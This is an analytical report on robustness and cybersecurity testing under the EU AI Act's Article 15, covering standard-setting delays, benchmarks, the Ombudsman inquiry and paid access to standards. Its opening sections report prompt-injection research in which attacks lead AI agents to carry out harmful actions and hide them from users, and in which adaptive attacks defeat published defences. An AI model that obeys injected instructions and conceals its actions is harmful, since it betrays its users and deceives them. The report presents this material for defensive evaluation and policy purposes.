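*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid it from the user. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

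Even at a success rate of 0.5%, attackers can get through by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.995^*n*, or 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. At a rate of 8.5%, it would reach 91% after 27 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failures and some scenarios are easier than others. But in the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

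The participants knew more about each scenario than a real attacker normally would, so the figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. They also cover only single-turn attacks on models from 2025 or earlier.

Automated attackers have since done better against some models. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) tested nine models. On one set of tasks, its attacker succeeded within ten tries in 3.3% of cases against Claude Opus 4.5 and 93.3% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone renting a model can therefore greatly reduce the risk by choosing carefully. Nobody has eliminated it, so the system around the model still has to limit what a successful injection can do.

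### Why a defence can pass a fixed test and still fail

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

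The two kinds of test measure different things. A fixed test measures the average over a list of known attacks:

(1/*n*) × (number of the *n* listed attacks that succeed)

An attacker will use the most effective attack they can find with their time and money. If a filter blocks 99 of 100 attacks in a test, its measured failure rate is 1%. But an attacker who discovers the one that works will use it every time, so the failure rate in practice is 100%.

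A fixed list of attacks also becomes a worse test over time, because developers train their models on published attacks. The score then measures how well the model has learned the list. A fixed test is much more useful for natural faults, such as a worn X-ray detector, because these faults do not adapt to exploit the software's weaknesses.

This matters for prEN 18282, the draft standard on AI cybersecurity, because its testing clause includes acceptance criteria. Meeting a criterion such as "blocks 99% of the attacks in the annex" would be easy to check but prove little. A better criterion would specify what the attacker knows about the defence, how many attempts they get, how much time and computing power they have, and whether skilled people take part. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) specifies some of these details by distinguishing an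 attacker who doesn't know the defence, one who can query the defended system for up to ten rounds, and one who reuses attacks developed on another system.

Two laboratories may get different results from an adaptive test because one has better attackers, whereas an inspector can repeat a fixed test exactly. A standard could sensibly require both, using the fixed test to catch known weaknesses with little effort and the adaptive test to decide whether the defence is good enough. It would also have to require a new adaptive test when the defence changes.

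### What 3,000 successful tests prove

For faults without an attacker, a provider can calculate how many tests it needs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the provider needs this chance to be at most 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that means 2,995 tests with no failures. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 tests, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. The provider has to decide in advance how many failures it will allow, because otherwise it could keep testing until the results met the target.

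The calculation depends on assumptions that often fail in practice:

- **The tests are independent.** If the 3,000 X-rays show only 100 patients, with 30 images each, they contain much less information. With a correlation of 0.5 between failures on the same patient's images, they are worth about 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194 independent tests. The provider could then claim only a failure rate below about 1.5%.
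- **The tests resemble actual use.** Suppose the software fails on 0.02% of images from old scanners and 5% of images from a new type. A test with old scanners alone has a 55% chance of showing no failures. If the new type later produces 40% of the images, the real failure rate is 2%, or 20 times the claimed limit.
- **The tester notices every failure.** A missed tumour doesn't count as an error if the radiologist who labelled the image missed it too.
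- **The provider tests one finished version.** If it tests 20 versions that all fail exactly once in 1,000 times, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes. After retraining, the provider needs new tests.

An attacker deliberately violates the second assumption. If only one input in a million makes the software fail, 3,000 random tests have a 0.3% chance of finding such an input, and the provider can truthfully report a very low failure rate. But an attacker who searches for such an input and finds it can submit it repeatedly.

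### Turning the Act into benchmarks

Several groups have tried to translate the AI Act into tests that a computer can run. The first was COMPL-AI, which ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released in October 2024 (INSAIT (2024)). It assesses language models with 27 benchmarks, according to its press release on Business Wire. According to *VERA* (2026), which presents a newer dashboard for assessing language models in light of the Act, COMPL-AI derives 18 technical requirements from the Act and connects 12 of them to public benchmarks. That leaves a third without a test. COMPL-AI's developers also say it is not official software for auditing legal compliance.

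*VERA* argues that research has concentrated on producing measurements and neglected how to interpret them. The criticism is fair, because a hospital can't use a robustness score of 0.83 unless it knows which disturbances the test included and what a good score would be.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into 43 criteria that software can check. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements, so the project chose its own and published each one for others to dispute. It describes its "failures" as gaps relative to its own reading of Articles 8 to 15. It has evaluated only two systems.

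More data can make the measured error rates of the hospital's lung software more precise, but it cannot settle which threshold to use. Suppose a sound test finds that the software misses 4% of cases at one threshold, with 50 false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients, and 2% at another, with 200 false alarms. Two laboratories should agree on these figures but could still disagree about which threshold is appropriate, because that depends on how harmful a missed case is, whether a radiologist also reads the image and how many unnecessary scans patients should have to accept.

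### What the Commission has done

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks. The recital behind it, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to EU law on measuring instruments, such as electricity meters. *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology* (Thiel, 2025) examines the Act for PTB, Germany's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. The comparison with meters is limited because an inspector can check a meter against a known amount of electricity, but there is no equally firm reference for a good decision on a benefit claim.

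Most of the Commission's published work so far covers either benchmarks in general or general-purpose models. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) reviews the weaknesses of AI benchmarks. According to the European Commission, it draws on about 110 studies and gives nine reasons for caution. In October 2025 the centre released six external studies on general-purpose models (Joint Research Centre, 2025), including Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025).

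In February 2026 the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre published a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can provide useful information about risks without placing an excessive burden on developers. The centre summarises it in *New paper in Science* (2026). The paper deals with the most advanced general-purpose models, but providers of high-risk systems have the same problem, usually with far smaller budgets.

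In November 2025, Tamponi and colleagues noted that the benchmarks and methods envisaged by Article 15(2) were still lacking. By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not endorsed any benchmark for the robustness of high-risk systems.

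## What companies, standard-setters and watchdogs report

No provider has yet had to comply with Article 15, so evidence on how companies will cope with it comes mostly from interviews, position papers and complaints. Better evidence could come from trial conformity assessments or from regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop AI systems under an authority's supervision. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have produced any published results on robustness or security under the Act.

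### What 23 organisations told interviewers

For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that build AI applications and intend to comply with the standards for high-risk systems. The organisations range from start-ups to large corporations and public bodies, in fields such as finance, healthcare, manufacturing and defence. Participants included Mistral, which develops language models, and the defence company Helsing.

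Kilian and colleagues found that organisations need at least 12 months to implement the standards, but expected them to get only six to eight, because the standards would appear around the beginning of 2026 and the requirements were then due to apply that August. *Making digital regulation work*, an OECD post about the same study, gives 6 to 12 months as a realistic period for a single standard. JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, was planning about 35 documents, though no provider would need all of them, because some only define terms and others concern one type of AI, such as computer vision.

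Lawmakers have since postponed the requirements, but providers may still have little time to prepare for those on cybersecurity. The quality management standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect more than 13 months before the rules start to apply to Annex III systems. If the cybersecurity standard is ready in April 2027, providers will have less than eight months, the same time pressure that the study described in 2025. They can gain time by working from the draft, but the final text may differ.

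The interviewees also expected significant yearly costs and complained that the requirements were ambiguous. Buying the standards is probably the smaller expense. Kilian and colleagues assume an average price of €100 to €300 per standard, so all 35 would cost between €3,500 and €10,500. A small company could easily spend more than that on staff time just to work out which ones apply.

Kilian and colleagues conclude that ISO/IEC 24029, the international series on the robustness of neural networks, needs additional guidance with practical metrics, thresholds and methods for specific uses. For some requirements, they prefer standards that set a performance level and let the provider choose how to reach it. The drafts published since then seem to let the provider choose both the level and the method.

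The study covered twenty-three organisations, many of them prominent, so it cannot show how common a problem is among European AI companies. The interviews took place before March 2025, but JTC 21 did not expect its first mature drafts until the end of that year. Companies without an expert on the committee were therefore estimating the cost of requirements they had not read.

The people involved had interests too. Kilian is on the board of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, an AI testing company where Ebel also works. Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. Companies that want a later deadline have little reason to give a low estimate of the time they need. The 12-month figure may still be right, but the OECD post does not confirm it independently, because it reports the same interviews.

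A later policy brief, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), draws on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 stakeholders, chosen to cover a broad range of views. Participants largely supported the Act's objectives but worried about applying it in practice, and human oversight was a recurring concern. A longer Bertelsmann Stiftung study with the same main title discusses much the same difficulties with standards as Kilian and colleagues: complexity, access, timing and representation. Interviews like these can show where companies are confused, but they can't establish whether the companies' products would withstand a fault or an attack.

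### How the standards fell behind

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025, a little over 23 months later. Kilian and colleagues cite a CEN figure of 28.5 months for the median time from a request to a finished standard. The committee therefore had less time than usual for an unusually difficult subject, and for the first year it worked from a law that was not final.

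In early 2025, Kilian and colleagues expected an extension to August of that year. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) was already circulating in January. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist who chairs the AIQI Consortium, later reported that adoption had slipped from August 2025 into 2026.

JTC 21's new formal deadline for the standards was August 2026, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the EU presentation to national governments. The requirements for Annex III systems were then due to start that same month, so providers would have had no time to apply the standards even if JTC 21 had met the deadline. The industry association Bitkom asked for 24 more months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. Lawmakers eventually granted 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 for Annex I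 products.

The presentation attributes the delay to the technical complexity of the work, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* adds causes in the technology itself, including random behaviour, dependence on data and immature methods of evaluation. These causes make standards for robustness and security especially difficult to write. For example, a committee would struggle to agree on a standard test for prompt injection if researchers keep breaking defences that passed the previous test.

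Some of the early drafts were also poor. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them, and the European Commission found problems with the level of technical detail, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The officials used a checklist that will also guide the final review before a standard gets legal effect. Three of its criteria could cause trouble for the standards on Article 15:

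- **A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices.** This is hard to reconcile with letting each provider set its own limit for acceptable failures.
- **Tests should be reproducible.** Fixed lists of attacks meet this criterion more easily than adaptive tests do.
- **A standard should not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably.** The scope and definitions of the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, arguably do both.

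The Commission could read these criteria leniently. It accepted EN 18286, but that decision gives little indication of how strictly officials will treat a robustness test, because a quality management standard mainly concerns a company's procedures.

The delay set back Article 15's robustness requirements more than its cybersecurity requirements. In early 2025 the standards bodies forecast a vote on the cybersecurity standard for 15 July 2026, but on that day German experts were still finishing their comments on the draft. The robustness requirements were part of the trustworthiness framework, which was due for a vote at the end of 2025 or 2026 (Kilian and colleagues give both dates), but JTC 21 restarted work on them in August 2026.

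### The emergency measures of October 2025

At a joint meeting from 14 to 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work so that the main standards would be available by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft could skip the final vote if its public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts in the announcement.

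The drafting group shifted influence within the committee. Working groups normally negotiate a text line by line, but they would now receive these six texts "for information and final comments". Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes the dispute as part of a wider conflict over working methods, participation rules and governance, with heated debates among the hundreds of experts involved. Smith sees a tension between speed and quality in it.

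CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and small businesses, and that anyone could still comment during the enquiry. This is true, but a comment is less likely to change the text when the committee may defer it to the next edition. A national standards body with one serious objection to a security requirement now has a reason to vote against the whole draft, since a yes vote could send the text straight to publication. This may have contributed to the quality management draft failing its enquiry in January 2026, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

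EN 18286 still came out within the target period. The cybersecurity standard is planned for January 2027, just after that period, and the robustness standard will come out much later. Without the measures, the cybersecurity draft might have been even later, but nobody can tell by how much.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The campaign group wanted the Commission to have the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents published, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September.

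The make-up of JTC 21's membership is disputed. Euronews (2025) reported that the campaign group had counted 143 members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, or 55% together. Civil society made up 9%. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Both figures could be roughly right. If all 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the share of members who do not come from companies would rise from 45% to 62%. But a consultant may be working for a software company, which is why the complaint asked for the names of clients. Kilian and colleagues go further than the campaign group, writing that large American technology and consulting firms often make up the majority on such committees. The count does not support this for JTC 21, since fewer than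 a quarter of the company and consultancy members came from US companies.

In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials described transparency as a key principle of standard-setting and pointed to the standards bodies' code of conduct. Under that code, participants should not reveal a speaker's identity or employer outside the official minutes without consent.

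The Commission gave the Ombudsman a longer defence in February 2026. It argued that drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of EU law, and that publishing the preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said that it did not hold a list of the experts' employers, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude every company that makes AI systems, along with the technical knowledge the committee needs. The last point is a strong argument against banning experts who work for these companies, but it does not justify keeping their employers secret.

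CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more to inform the public about AI than was usual for other standards. They mentioned a website for the committee and a newsletter on inclusiveness, which then had about 500 subscribers.

In a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho acknowledged that the Commission had clarified its monitoring role. She was not fully satisfied, however, and asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

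The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also made several suggestions for making those bodies more transparent. She announced the outcome two days later under a headline about the request for transparency, which could give the impression that the Commission had lost.

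The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions. prEN 18282 lets providers depart from techniques that are "not reasonably attainable", but readers currently cannot look up who proposed this exception or what the other experts said about it.

Some critics think more openness would not be enough. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw argue that the Commission itself should take charge of politically contentious standards for digital products and issue them as common specifications. Yeung names JTC 21's work as a good example. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) also warns that relying on private standards and assessments could weaken democratic oversight. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning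 common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It might also issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay.

### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies hold the copyright in their standards and finance themselves partly by selling them. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that people should be able to read the law for free. The Commission refused two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, access to several harmonised standards, and they challenged the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that such standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

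The judgment concerned the EU's rules on access to documents, so it obliges the Commission to disclose standards on request but does not require CEN and CENELEC to stop selling them. The Commission reads the judgment as covering a standard only once its reference is in the Official Journal. On that reading, anyone can now request EN 18286 but not prEN 18282, and the right to free access begins only after the public enquiry, when it is too late to influence the text.

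The Commission also argues that there cannot be an overriding public interest in releasing minutes or expert contributions, because they have no legal effects. This does not follow from the judgment. The Court found one good reason for disclosure and did not rule out others. Anjinho noted in her letter that the Court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024 to protect their copyright in standards that become part of European ones. Kilian and colleagues warn that, depending on the outcome, Europe could lose ISO and IEC's contributions. That would seriously affect JTC 21, which bases about two-thirds of its projects on international standards or develops them jointly with the two bodies. The cybersecurity draft would be less affected because it makes no other standard compulsory. Robustness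 depends more on international work, which produced the existing methods for testing neural networks.

A €150 standard is a minor expense for a provider that sells high-risk systems. The price matters more to people who want to check the provider's claims, such as a patient group or a journalist, and who may need several standards to understand one product. Kilian and colleagues also see a risk for very small companies that cannot afford the standards. Although the standards are voluntary, an authority may be suspicious of a product that does not follow them, so these companies could start at a disadvantage.

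### Who will check compliance

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems after sale. Before sale, some products need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved. It is uncertain whether there will be enough of either, partly because estimates of how many systems they will handle differ widely.

Kilian and colleagues collected three such estimates. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment expected 5% to 15% of European AI providers to be affected. The German initiative appliedAI classified at least 18% of 106 AI systems as high-risk in 2023, and in a 2022 industry survey the high-risk share was 33% of 113 companies. All three estimates predate the final Act and the new definition of a safety component.

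Notified bodies will assess only a small share of these systems, because providers assess nearly all Annex III systems themselves. Any shortage is more likely to affect medical devices and other Annex I products, for which the bodies need people who understand both the product and machine learning. National authorities, by contrast, have to supervise many self-assessed systems, and will often see a product's test results only after something has gone wrong.

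Assessors also need a method, and in early 2025 JTC 21's plans included a standard for assessing technical solutions to AI-specific vulnerabilities, though the project did not yet have a number. In the meantime, assessors could borrow tests from two other sources. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published criteria for AI cloud services in 2021 that cover security and robustness, among other subjects. A consortium including Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC and TÜV AI Lab has been developing a voluntary quality standard for AI below the high-risk level. Neither source gives assessors a basis for telling a provider that a measured failure rate is too high for Article 15.
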